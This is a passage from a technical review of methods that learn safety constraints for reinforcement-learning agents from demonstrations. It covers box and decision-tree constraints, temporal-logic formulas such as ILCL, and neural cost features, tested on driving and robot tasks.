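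The learner treats the place where each trajectory ended as the demonstrator's goal and assigns a reward of 1 for reaching it, so it does not need the demonstrators' rewards in advance.

Baert and colleagues tested the method on two simulated road junctions, each on a map of five by five cells. At a junction with traffic lights, the method learned 13 rules. Nine kept cars on the road and four forbade driving through a red light. At a junction where traffic from the right had priority, it learned seven rules, one of which forbade every action except standing still when a car was coming from the right.

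They then removed the forbidden actions from the choices of a new agent and trained it to reach its goal. For comparison, they trained one agent without constraints and another with the individual state-action pairs that the learner had marked, without the general rules. The table gives the estimated probability of breaking a true traffic rule, averaged over 400 trained agents:

| Agent | Lights, during training | Lights, after training | Priority, during training | Priority, after training |
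|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 32% | 3.6% | 13% | 0.43% |
| Marked pairs only | 25% | 1.1% | 9% | 0.36% |
| General rules | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The marked pairs helped only a little, so most of the benefit came from generalising. The zeros also reflect how the researchers enforced the rules, because an agent that cannot choose a forbidden action never breaks a learned rule, even early in training. A budget would not guarantee this.

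Generalisation can also spread an error. If the light was green in every demonstration, the learner has no examples of cars stopped at a red light and may infer that cars must never be in front of one. More demonstrations made such mistakes less common. More rounds of learning forbade more state-action pairs, so the rules allowed fewer dangerous actions but also excluded more harmless ones.

The method works only for small problems because it goes through every state and action in each round. The rule search took most of the running time, and although the rules sped up later training, they saved no time overall.

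### Boxes around hazards

When measurements are continuous, it is impossible to list every state, but a rule can still enclose a region. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) starts with a grid. Like other methods that infer a prohibition when a demonstrator passes up a reward, it assumes a skilled demonstrator and a known objective, such as taking the shortest path. It generates higher-scoring trajectories that the robot could have followed, each of which must violate the unknown constraint somewhere.

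An integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, combines this information. Each cell $z$ has a variable $O(z)$, equal to 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The program looks for values such that

$$\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{better trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1$$

for every demonstration and every better trajectory. The first condition makes all the cells on a demonstration safe. The second makes at least one cell on a better trajectory unsafe, without specifying which. A better trajectory that differs from a demonstration in only one cell is therefore the most informative, because that cell must be the unsafe one.

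A five-by-five grid has $2^{25}$ possible unsafe sets, about 34 million. In one example with a U-shaped hazard, four demonstrations reduced these to 256, and adding the better trajectories left three.

Grids become impractical when there are many measurements. With ten divisions per measurement, six measurements give a million cells, whereas a box needs only 12 numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each measurement. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) let the integer program choose these limits directly. Every point on a demonstration must lie outside every box, so it must be beyond at least one of each box's limits, and a yes-or-no variable records which. Every better trajectory must have at least one point inside some box. If no single box meets these conditions, the program tries two, then three, and so on. The unsafe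 region is therefore an "or" of boxes, each of which is an "and" of several limits.

This method needed three boxes for another U-shaped hazard and recovered its shape exactly from six demonstrations. A diagonal bar was harder because its edges do not line up with the measurements. Reproducing it exactly would take infinitely many boxes, although six were enough to satisfy all the conditions from four demonstrations. A neural network trained on the same data did about as well on the bar.

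The boxes did better than the network in tests with more measurements. For a robot arm with seven joints, the method learned limits on the hand's position and orientation from seven simulated demonstrations. It nearly recovered them from five demonstrations that a person had recorded in virtual reality. For a quadrotor drone, it recovered the limits on three rates of rotation from two demonstrations. However, the true constraints in these tests were boxes, just as the true costs in CoCoRL's tests were linear, and the researchers had chosen informative demonstrations. The integer program also grows with the number of trajectories, so large datasets are a problem.

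*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) allows for a less skilled demonstrator and a learner that is unsure of the objective. Each demonstration only has to be locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. The method expresses this condition as equations within the integer program and doesn't need to generate better trajectories. It handled constraints on as many as 23 measurements.

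A neural network can learn readable rules too. Baert, Leroux and Simoens, in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (2023), trained one network to reproduce the states in the demonstrations and then gave it states from an agent that ignored the constraint. States that this agent favoured but that the network reproduced poorly were probably forbidden. A second network, whose layers represent comparisons, "and" and "or", learned to separate these states from the safe ones. In a navigation task with two coordinates, it produced the rule

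$$x < 10.9 \;\wedge\; y > 7.6$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". To measure how well this matched the true forbidden region, they divided the area that the two regions share by the area that they cover together, which gave 0.86. They also added demonstrators who ignored the constraint. The overlap fell to 0.81 when these made up 10% of the data, 0.67 at 20% and 0.40 at 30%. They concluded that the method tolerates up to 20%, but at that level the boundary on $y$ had already moved from 7.6 to 4.4.

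### Boxes around safe behaviour

The box and network methods infer what is forbidden by comparing demonstrations with more rewarding behaviour, so they require information about the task and how the robot moves. The one-class decision tree that Baert and colleagues proposed in December 2023 learns a constraint without this information by drawing boxes around the safe data and forbidding everything outside them.

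The tree treats every step of every demonstration as a separate data point, whereas CoCoRL uses one point per demonstrator. The algorithm starts with one large box that contains all the points, then processes one feature at a time. It estimates how common each value of the feature is by replacing every point with a small bump and adding the bumps together. The resulting curve has peaks, called modes, where the data are concentrated. The algorithm divides the feature's range into intervals around these modes, each with a lower and an upper limit.

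The algorithm scores each feature's division by how cleanly it separates the data and keeps the best one. Each interval in that division becomes a branch of the tree, and the algorithm repeats the procedure within each branch. The final branches correspond to boxes, which together make up the safe region.

To turn the tree into a formula $\varphi$ that is true of violations and false of safe steps, suppose that a branching point divides feature $f_j$ into intervals from $L_n$ to $R_n$. A step is a violation if its value lies outside all of these intervals, or if it lies in one of them but breaks a limit further down that branch:

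$$\varphi = \bigwedge_n \big(f_j < L_n \,\vee\, f_j > R_n\big) \;\vee\; \bigvee_n \big(L_n \le f_j \le R_n \,\wedge\, \varphi_n\big)$$

Here $\vee$ means "or", and $\varphi_n$ is the formula for branch $n$, which is false when the branch has no further divisions. The published formula has "or" where the first part of this one has "and". With two separate intervals, the published version would count every step as a violation, but the paper's worked example uses the version given here. Multiplying out the brackets gives a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of "and" clauses. Baert and colleagues also forbid any value below the lowest or above the highest in the demonstrations.

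Their navigation example has two features, the coordinates $x$ and $y$. An agent starts at $(0.1, 0.1)$ and must reach $(0.9, 0.9)$, but a forbidden rectangle blocks the direct route. Three demonstrations go around it, first to the right and then upwards. The tree divides $x$ into two intervals, from 0.1 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 0.9. In the first, $y$ stays between 0.1 and 0.3, and in the second, it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The safe region is therefore a low, wide box joined to a tall, narrow one, and six clauses describe everything outside it:

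| Clause | After pruning |
|---|---|
| $x < 0.1$ | removed |
| $x > 0.9$ | removed |
| $0.1 < x < 0.7$ and $y < 0.1$ | removed |
| $0.1 < x < 0.7$ and $y > 0.3$ | kept |
| $0.7 < x < 0.9$ and $y < 0.1$ | removed |
| $0.7 < x < 0.9$ and $y > 0.9$ | removed |

No collection of limits on weighted sums of $x$ and $y$ could describe this region. The points $(0.4, 0.2)$ and $(0.8, 0.8)$ are both safe, so any such collection that allows both must also allow the point halfway between them, $(0.6, 0.5)$. But this point breaks the fourth clause. (The 2023 paper mistakenly calls the region convex.)

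Pruning removes clauses that probably do not matter. While an agent trains with the full formula, the program counts how often it checks each clause and how often the agent violates it. It then deletes the clauses with a low ratio of violations to checks. An agent that takes the direct route often breaks the fourth clause, which suggests that the demonstrators had a reason to avoid that region. The other clauses cover places that the agent has little reason to visit. The program favours shorter clauses by checking them first.

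This reasoning again depends on the reward, which determines where the agent tries to go. If the goal were at $(0.05, 0.9)$, the agent would often violate the first clause. Pruning also considers only how often violations happen, not how much harm they do. In Baert and colleagues' published examples, the threshold was 0.001, so pruning removed any clause that the agent violated in fewer than one in 1,000 checks, even if a single violation would have been disastrous.

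They trained the final agent with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the adjustable penalty on cost described earlier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. In the navigation example, every step in the forbidden region would have a cost of 1, no matter how deep inside the agent was.

### Tests on simulated robots and motorway traffic

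Baert and colleagues tested the tree in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. They used two robots: Point, which is simple, and Car, which is harder to steer. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a target while avoiding hazards, and in the Push task, it had to push a box there. The 20 features were the robot's velocity and acceleration in two directions and the readings of 16 sensors for nearby hazards. A reading of 1 meant the robot was inside a hazard.

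They first trained an expert with the true constraints and used its behaviour as the demonstrations. The table shows the results for new agents that trained on the same task with the tree's constraints, averaged over ten random seeds:

| Robot and task | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 13.9 ± 1.7 | 27.9 ± 5.0 |
| Car, Goal | 15.1 ± 3.1 | 33.7 ± 5.3 |
| Point, Push | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 26.2 ± 7.3 |
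| Car, Push | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 24.6 ± 10.6 |

These rewards and costs were close to the expert's. The Goal results are more informative, because even the expert earned little reward on Push. The costs are well above zero, so neither the agents nor the expert always avoided the hazards, and the "safe" demonstrations must have contained violations.

The same group's earlier method, which represents the cost with a neural network, failed to produce a satisfactory policy on these tasks. Baert and colleagues attributed the failure to the tasks being much more complex than the ones they had designed the method for. One method's failure is weak evidence that trees work better than neural networks in general.

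For Point on the Goal task, the pruned formula had 18 clauses. Some set a minimum distance from hazards in a particular direction, but others limited velocity and acceleration, which were not hazards in this task. The tree can't distinguish high speeds the expert avoided for safety from high speeds it just didn't need.

The depth of the tree, the number of successive divisions it allows, controls how closely the boxes fit the data. Baert and colleagues compared depths from 6 to 10 for Car on the Push task. Deeper trees forbid more, so agents tend to stay closer to the demonstrations and incur less cost. But the agents may also lose reward, because the tree forbids harmless behaviour that the expert never showed. Baert and colleagues picked the best depth separately for each task, which would be harder in a real application, where nobody knows the true cost.

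The second set of tests used highD, the dataset of German motorway traffic recordings mentioned earlier. The ten features described the car's speed along and across the road and its distances to surrounding vehicles and the road's edges. Baert and colleagues trained agents on a small set of 52 scenarios and on the full set of 3,000. They measured the share of trips that ended in a collision or off the road, because nobody knew the true constraints on the human drivers.

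They compared the tree with an agent that had no constraints and with one whose reward included hand-designed penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. On both sets of scenarios, the agents with learned rules left the road less often, had fewer collisions and earned more reward than either alternative. The higher reward is surprising because a constraint cannot raise the highest possible reward. If all the agents received the same score for the same driving, the rules must have made good driving easier to learn, perhaps by helping the agents avoid crashes early in training.

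The motorway results show that a tree can learn useful limits from human behaviour, but neither of the other agents learned constraints from the demonstrations. Baert and colleagues did not run a linear method in their tests. They could not have used one-hot features, but they could have given CoCoRL the same 20 or 10 features as the tree, or indicators for a range of speeds and distances. They suggested that the tree is less likely than CoCoRL to overfit because it uses only the most informative features, but did not test this. Their experiments therefore do not show how much safety or reward an agent would lose with a linear cost on the same problems.

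## The case for temporal logic

A decision tree can forbid a small gap to the car ahead, but it judges each step separately, and many traffic rules depend on what happened earlier. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated German motorway law into formulas in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. When another driver cuts in and leaves too little room, one of their rules gives the car behind a fixed time to restore a safe distance. The same small gap may therefore be lawful one second after the cut-in and unlawful ten seconds later, so any rule based only on the present gap and speeds must be wrong in one of the two cases.

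Temporal logic can express such rules because it adds operators for order and time to "and", "or" and "not". Engineers often write the formulas by hand. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a language model to rank possible driving actions, then combines each action with formal traffic rules and discards any that would leave the car without a safe and lawful trajectory. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that temporal logic is also the dominant language for specifying what language-model agents may do. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains the alternative to writing a formula, which is to learn one from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour.

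### Always, eventually, until and release

Four operators do most of the work:

| Operator | Meaning | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Always, $\Box\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at every step | The car never exceeds the speed limit |
| Eventually, $\Diamond\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some step | The car reaches its exit |
| Until, $\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds at some step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before it | The car stays behind the lorry until the left lane is clear |
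| Release, $\psi\,\mathcal{R}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds up to and including the first step at which $\psi$ holds, or throughout if $\psi$ never holds | A green light releases the car from staying behind the stop line |

"Until" and "release" differ when the awaited event never happens. If the traffic light breaks and stays red, a car that waits behind the line satisfies the release formula but fails the corresponding until formula, which requires the light to turn green even though the car can't control it.

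The operators can be nested. The formula $\Box(\text{cut-in} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{safe gap})$ requires a safe gap after every cut-in but sets no deadline. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, note that linear temporal logic, the basic version used here, cannot model a duration. Metric and signal temporal logic can, because they attach a time interval to an operator. Replacing $\Diamond$ with $\Diamond_{[0,3]}$ would give the car three seconds to reach a safe gap.

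### From true or false to a degree

A formula is either true or false of a run, which gives a learning algorithm little information. If cars must stay at least 20 metres apart, a car that comes within 18 metres of another breaks the rule just as a car that crashes does. Researchers therefore often use a robustness score, which is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when it does not. The size of the score measures the margin.

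For a comparison such as "gap above 20", the score at each step is the gap minus 20. "And" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over all steps, and "eventually" takes the largest. For a run with gaps of 30, 25, 18 and 22 metres, "always above 20" scores $-2$ and "eventually above 20" scores 10. "Until" combines the two operations:

$$\rho(\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi) = \max_{t}\; \min\Big(\rho(\psi,t),\; \min_{t'<t} \rho(\varphi,t')\Big)$$

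For each step $t$ at which the awaited event might count as having happened, the formula takes the lowest value up to that step, then takes the highest of these values.

The score has weaknesses as a measure of harm. One step at 18 metres scores the same as a hundred such steps, because only the worst step matters. When a rule combines a distance with a speed, the score depends on the units chosen for each.

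### Avoid blue until green

The clearest argument for temporal logic is a rule that comes from a robot navigation task in *ILCL*: avoid the blue region until you have reached the green one. A small example shows why no cost on single steps can express it. A robot starts in a central cell $H$, with a green cell $G$ to its left, a blue cell $B$ to its right and the goal above. It makes two trips:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
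|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 (allowed) | $H$, left | $G$, right | $H$, right | $B$, left | $H$, up |
| Trip 2 (forbidden) | $H$, right | $B$, left | $H$, left | $G$, right | $H$, up |

Both trips consist of the same five state-action pairs in a different order. Without discounting, the total cost of each is

$$c(H,\text{left}) + c(G,\text{right}) + c(H,\text{right}) + c(B,\text{left}) + c(H,\text{up})$$

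whatever the function $c$ is. A decision tree or a neural network that assigns costs to these pairs faces the same problem as a weighted sum, so the difficulty has nothing to do with linearity.

Discounting gives the two trips different totals, since later costs count for less, but it does not express the rule. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cost of 1 on blue and $-1$ on green gives about $-0.17$ for trip 1 and $0.17$ for trip 2, so a budget of zero allows the first and rules out the second. However, a robot that entered blue first could still meet the budget by returning to green once more, which would lower its total to about $-0.42$.

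Many temporal formulas do not have this problem. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Model Checking*, show that for "always $\varphi$" we can assign a positive cost to every step where $\varphi$ is false, so that the total is zero exactly when the run satisfies the formula. For "until", they count violations until the awaited event happens and add a cost of 1 if it never does. The total is 0 for trip 1 and 1 for trip 2, but the cost of standing in blue now depends on the past.

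### Moving the memory into the state

The robot does not need to remember its whole past to apply this cost. After each step, a program can replace the formula with whatever the rest of the run must still satisfy, a procedure that Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, call formula progression. For "avoid blue until green", only three possibilities arise:

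| Memory so far | Cell entered | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for green | Neither colour | Waiting for green |
| Waiting for green | Green | Satisfied |
| Waiting for green | Blue | Broken |
| Satisfied or broken | Any | No change |

This table is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of memory values as it reads a sequence. If the designer adds the memory value to the robot's state, the two trips no longer contain the same states. In trip 1 the robot enters blue with the memory at "satisfied", while in trip 2 its memory changes from "waiting" to "broken". The designer can then express the formula exactly by assigning a cost of 1 to that change and another to ending the episode while still waiting. This makes the problem an ordinary CMDP again.

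A linear cost can capture order and duration if someone supplies features that record the relevant history. A feature equal to 1 when the robot enters blue while waiting for green, and 0 otherwise, gives CoCoRL all the information it needs to limit such events. In the motorway example, the time since the last cut-in would be enough. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff describe hiding temporal information inside predicates in this way as a workaround for logics that have no temporal operators.

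Remembering only what the rule requires takes far less memory than remembering the whole history. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) warns that a naive method for history-dependent tasks takes time exponential in the length of the episode. With four possible moves at each step, there are about $10^{15}$ different sequences of 25 moves, but this rule needs only three memory values. Other rules need more values. An automaton that checks whether a robot has visited ten places in any order needs 1,024, one for each set of places the robot may already have visited.

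The policy also needs the memory as an input. In one of Belzner and Wirsing's experiments, an agent had to follow a moving particle as closely as possible but was allowed to come too close only once or four times, depending on the test. They added a counter to the state, which turned this limit into a condition on single steps, but did not give the counter to the policy. The agent could therefore learn to be careful in general, but not to become more careful once it had reached the limit.

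### Searching for a formula

If nobody knows what the robot should remember, a learner can search for a formula and build the automaton from it. Inverse Logic-Constraint Learning (ILCL), which Cho, Jang and Park developed in 2025, does this from demonstrations and a known task reward. It adapts the two-player game that Kim and colleagues used for costs on single steps. One player proposes a constraint, the other trains a policy to maximize reward under it, and they take turns.

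The constraint player scores a formula by the share of the learner's own runs that violate it, or gives it zero if any demonstration violates it. Suppose the unconstrained robot crosses blue on its way to green. "Always avoid blue" rules out those runs, but if some demonstrators crossed blue after reaching green, that formula scores zero and the constraint player picks "avoid blue until green" instead. The policy player then trains under the new formula, and its runs become negative examples for the next one.

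The search begins with simple formulas. Each of the $\kappa$ state variables can be above or below a threshold, which gives $2\kappa$ basic comparisons. Applying "next" (true at the following step), "eventually" and "always" to each comparison gives $6\kappa$ formulas. "Until" and "release" each take an ordered pair of comparisons, adding $2 \times (2\kappa)^2 = 8\kappa^2$ more. For 22 state variables, the total is $132 + 3{,}872 = 4{,}004$. To save time, Cho and colleagues build these formulas from only some of the variables, and they add random, more complicated formulas.

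A genetic algorithm then improves the collection. It represents each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and comparisons at the ends. It creates new formulas by exchanging branches between two trees or by replacing, deleting or inserting parts of one. A separate numerical search finds the thresholds that give each tree its best score. The algorithm then subtracts a penalty proportional to $(\text{number of nodes} - 2)^2$ from each score and keeps the formulas with the highest results.

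"Always avoid blue" has two nodes, the operator and the comparison, and so has no penalty. "Avoid blue until green" has three nodes and a small penalty, while a formula with eight nodes has a penalty 36 times as large. The penalty discourages needlessly complicated formulas, but it can also favour the wrong rule. If no demonstrator happened to cross blue after green, both short formulas would fit the demonstrations, and the penalty would favour the simpler, stricter one.

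### Spreading a violation over the episode

The policy player adds the automaton's memory to the state, as in the example, but it bases costs on whole runs instead of assigning them only at the moment of violation. Each run gets a cost between 0 and 1, which combines a fixed amount for any violation with an amount that grows as the robustness score becomes more negative. Each combination of state, memory and action then receives the average cost of the stored runs in which it appears.

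Suppose the robot has stored equal numbers of trips 1 and 2, and a violation costs 1. Without the memory, all five state-action pairs appear equally often in good and bad runs, so each receives a cost of 0.5 and the robot learns nothing. With the memory, moving right from $H$ while waiting for green appears only in trip 2 and receives a cost of 1, and every step of trip 1 receives 0. An ordinary algorithm with an adjustable penalty can use these costs.

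Because of the averaging, a harmless step that often occurs in bad runs also looks costly, like the mislabelled safe steps in the method of Chirra and colleagues.

After several rounds of the game, the program has several formulas. The last is not always the best, so the program selects the one whose policy acts most like the demonstrators.

### What the search recovered

Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on four simulated tasks. In the two navigation tasks, a robot moved among coloured regions. In the wiping task, a roller had to press on a surface between two points and stay off it elsewhere. In the last task, a gripper inserted a thin peg into a shallow hole while keeping it in contact with the hole and one jaw.

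| Task | State variables | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1: always avoid red, and avoid blue until green | 10 | 20 |
| Navigation 2: visit red, green and blue in that order | 10 | 20 |
| Wiping | 9 | 100 |
| Peg insertion | 22 | 100 |

The next table compares the true formulas with examples of learned ones. In it, $r$, $g$ and $b$ are the distances to the nearest red, green and blue regions, $f$ is the contact force and $x$ is the roller's position relative to the starting point. For the peg, $\theta$ is the tilt, $j$ the distance from the jaw and $h$ the distance from the hole.

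| Task | True formula | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | $\Box\, r>0.2 \,\wedge\, (b>0.25 \;\mathcal{U}\; g<0.08)$ | $(\Box\, r>0.205 \,\wedge\, b>0.267) \;\mathcal{U}\; g<0.081$ |
| Navigation 2 | $\Diamond(r<0.06 \wedge \Diamond(g<0.05 \wedge \Diamond\, b<0.04))$ | $(\Diamond\, b<0.041 \;\mathcal{U}\; g<0.049) \;\mathcal{U}\; r<0.061$ |
| Wiping | $f<0.05 \;\mathcal{U}\; (\Box f>1.6 \;\mathcal{R}\; {-0.1}<x<0.1)$ | $\Box f>1.661 \;\mathcal{R}\; (f<0.062 \;\mathcal{U}\; {-0.076}<x<0.099)$ |
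| Peg insertion | $\Diamond(\theta>34.88° \wedge (\theta<4.217° \;\mathcal{R}\; j<0.0053) \wedge \Box h<0.0072)$ | $\Diamond(34.68°<\theta<39.44° \wedge (\theta<0.241° \;\mathcal{R}\; j<0.0055) \wedge \Box h<0.0072)$ |

The first learned formula places its brackets differently from the true one but means almost the same thing. Unless the robot starts in green, "always avoid red" must hold from the first step, so it covers the whole run. The second formula looks quite different from the true one. It requires that green still lies ahead at every step before the robot reaches red, and that blue still lies ahead at every step before it reaches green. If the regions are well separated and the robot does not start in red, this requires the same order as the true formula.

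Small errors in the thresholds can still matter. The second learned formula lets the robot count red and blue as visited from slightly too far away, and in new environments 18.5% of the runs that satisfied it violated the true formula. The learned peg formula has an upper tilt limit of 39.44° that the true formula lacks.

In the environments where it learned, ILCL had the lowest violation rate on all four tasks and earned about as much reward as the demonstrators. Its highest violation rate, 32.5%, was on the first navigation task, which has the blue-and-green rule. This was 50.4% lower than the rate of the best alternative, Hier-AIRL, which infers a reward and divides the behaviour into stages. On the wiping task, Hier-AIRL violated the constraint in 21% of runs but earned little reward.

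ILCL's constraint failed in almost a third of runs, so it is a weak safeguard. The measure is strict, because one bad step makes the whole run count as a violation, and ILCL's violations were the mildest on average. But in Zhao and colleagues' example, one bad step is enough to break the glass.

Three of the alternatives, including the method of Kim and colleagues, were neural methods that learn a cost for single steps. They received the same constraint-related features as ILCL, such as the distances to the coloured regions, but had much higher violation rates. On the wiping and peg tasks, two of them earned high rewards because they largely ignored the constraint.

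This failure is unsurprising given the example with the two trips. Cho and colleagues did not give the neural methods a feature recording whether the robot had already reached green, so the comparison shows that these tasks need memory, but not that the memory must come from a formula. ILCL also had an advantage because the true constraints were temporal formulas built from the same operators and comparisons that it searches, much as CoCoRL had an advantage with linear costs and the box methods had one with boxes.

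### Filling in a template

If a person knows the general form of a rule, a program only has to learn its numbers. The method in Yifru and Baheri (2024), *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, starts with ten safe runs, ten unsafe runs and a template in signal temporal logic, such as "always stay between a left and a right boundary", with the two positions left blank. It chooses the numbers that best separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones and trains a policy under the resulting constraint. An expert then labels 50 new runs as safe or unsafe, and the cycle repeats until enough of the new runs are safe. In the experiments, a program with access to the true constraint labelled the runs instead of an expert.

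With two unknown boundaries, the method needed nine rounds on average, or about 450 labels. It placed the boundaries at $-0.93$ and $1.064$, compared with true values of $-1.20$ and $1.0$. For a running robot with a speed limit of 3.21, it learned a limit of 3.35 after about 300 labels.

The hardest test had eight circular hazards, and the method needed about 850 labels to learn their 16 coordinates. It placed one hazard's centre 0.6 from its true position, although the hazards had a radius of 0.4. Policies trained with the learned constraint violated it about 24 times per episode, compared with 49 for an unconstrained policy and 5 for one given the true hazards.

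All three templates have the form "always not $\psi$", where $\psi$ describes a single state, so Yifru and Baheri give each violating step a cost of 1 and use no automaton. Their results suggest that a learner can find thresholds from labelled runs, but do not cover rules about order or duration. A decision tree could express the boundaries and the speed limit just as well. *Video2STL* (2026) also uses templates with blank numbers, and fits them to recordings of expert movement.

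### Asking questions and repairing recordings

Roy and Huang's learner works without a template or expert-chosen demonstrations. It lists all formulas up to a certain size that are consistent with a teacher's answers so far, picks two that classify some run differently, and queries the teacher on whether that run is acceptable. To distinguish "avoid blue until green" from "eventually reach green", it could use a run that enters blue and then green. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. The robot never has to carry out the run, so queries about dangerous behaviour are harmless.

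In one example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At first, the learner's formula required only that a delivery come at some point after each pickup. The learner then submitted a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, and the teacher rejected it, which ruled out that formula. The learner needed 16 labelled runs to find the right formula with one hint in ordinary language, and 20 without it.

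When it compared all remaining candidates, the learner identified all 36 target formulas, from as many as 5.1 million possibilities. After ten initial labelled runs, it needed an average of 6.2 more labelled runs when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 more in simulated environments, where many sequences cannot occur. The test conditions were favourable because the teacher was a program that never made a mistake, the learner knew the size of the target to within one node, and it started with ready-made events such as "pickup", so it had no thresholds to find.

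Real recordings contain errors, and a single one can lead ILCL to the wrong formula. If a sensor fails to register that a demonstrator reached green, a permitted move into blue looks like a violation, and the true formula scores zero. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) handles such errors by considering, for each recording, every sequence that differs from it in at most $k$ true-or-false entries. The learned formula must fit at least one of these sequences, so the true formula can still fit if one of them restores the missing green entry.

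In their tests, this method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than earlier methods did. But the groups grow quickly with $k$. A recording of 50 steps with three events has 151 possible versions when $k$ is 1 and 11,326 when $k$ is 2. The method also needs examples of both good and bad behaviour.

All of these methods need someone to name the events or measurements that the formulas are built from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) instead uses runs labelled for safety to train a neural network that compresses the history of a run into a list of numbers. The list serves the same purpose as the automaton's memory, but the network learns what to store in it.

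## The case for learning the features

In every method described in detail so far, a person chose the measurements. CoCoRL received an indicator for tailgating, the decision tree received distances to surrounding cars, and ILCL received distances to coloured regions. A neural network can instead learn features from raw measurements. If it learns good ones, the choice between a weighted sum and a richer form may matter little, because a weighted sum of the right features can describe almost any constraint on individual steps.

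Three of CoCoRL's critics had already taken this way out themselves. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, started from a cost that was a weighted sum of hand-written features. They noted that it could only learn costs linear in those features, which is the objection that Baert, Leroux and Simoens made to CoCoRL seven months later. Their remedy was to keep the weighted sum and let a network supply the features:

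$$c(s,a) = w^\top \mathbf{f}_\theta(s,a)$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_\theta(s,a)$ is the list of numbers that a network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ computes from the state and action. Training changes both $\theta$ and the feature weights $w$. The weight on a feature rises when the learner's policy accumulates more of that feature than the demonstrators do, and is never negative. With fixed features, choosing the weights is a convex problem, so gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, finds the best ones. This is no longer guaranteed when the features also change.

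### How a weighted sum can turn a corner

Most networks end in a weighted sum. The layers before it take weighted sums of their own inputs and bend each one, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. Two such units are enough for the speed limits from the German motorways:

$$f_1 = \max(0,\; 20.67 - v), \qquad f_2 = \max(0,\; v - 47.47)$$

Their sum is zero between the limits and positive outside them. The car that always drives at 34 now has a cost of zero, while the car that drives at 10 or 58 with equal probability has an average cost of about 10.6 per step.

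The same trick works for the navigation example in which the tree forbade $x$ below 0.7 together with $y$ above 0.3. One limit on three bent features describes that corner. The rule is that $f_1 - f_2 - f_3$ must not exceed zero:

| Point | $f_1=\max(0,\,0.7-x)$ | $f_2=\max(0,\,x-0.7)$ | $f_3=\max(0,\,1-x-y)$ | $f_1-f_2-f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2), safe | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| (0.8, 0.8), safe | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
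| (0.6, 0.5), forbidden | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The combination equals the smaller of $0.7-x$ and $y-0.3$, so it is positive exactly when both comparisons hold. It would make a poor cost because negative values on safe steps would offset positive values on unsafe ones. Constraint networks therefore often pass the final weighted sum through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid always increases, so a threshold on its output is still a threshold on the weighted sum.

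Networks have an advantage over one-hot features because they apply what they learn about one state to similar states. Expressive power alone is a weak argument for networks, because while a large enough network can approximate any continuous cost on single steps, one-hot features can also represent any cost in a finite problem.

Safe demonstrations alone are not enough to learn the features. A feature that always equals 1 would fit the demonstrations perfectly, but it would also give every policy the same feature expectations (over episodes of equal length), so CoCoRL would accept every policy as safe. The learner also needs some other behaviour to contrast with the demonstrations.

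### Training a policy and a cost in turn

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, get this contrast from the learner's own policy. In their example, an agent can reach its goal over a lower bridge or by a longer route over an upper one. A lion occupies the lower bridge in the real world but not in the simulator. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. An agent trained in the simulator takes the lower bridge, so the learner raises the cost of being there, since only the agent went that way. It then retrains the agent under the new cost and repeats the comparison until the agent and the expert behave alike.

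The method builds on the work of Scobee and Sastry, who added forbidden states and actions to a list one at a time. A list is impractical when states are continuous, so Anwar and colleagues replaced it with a network $q_\theta(s,a)$ that gives a score near 1 to permitted steps and near 0 to forbidden ones. The cost of a step is $1-q_\theta(s,a)$. The score of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is the product of its steps' scores, and the learner adjusts the network in the direction

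$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(\tau_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

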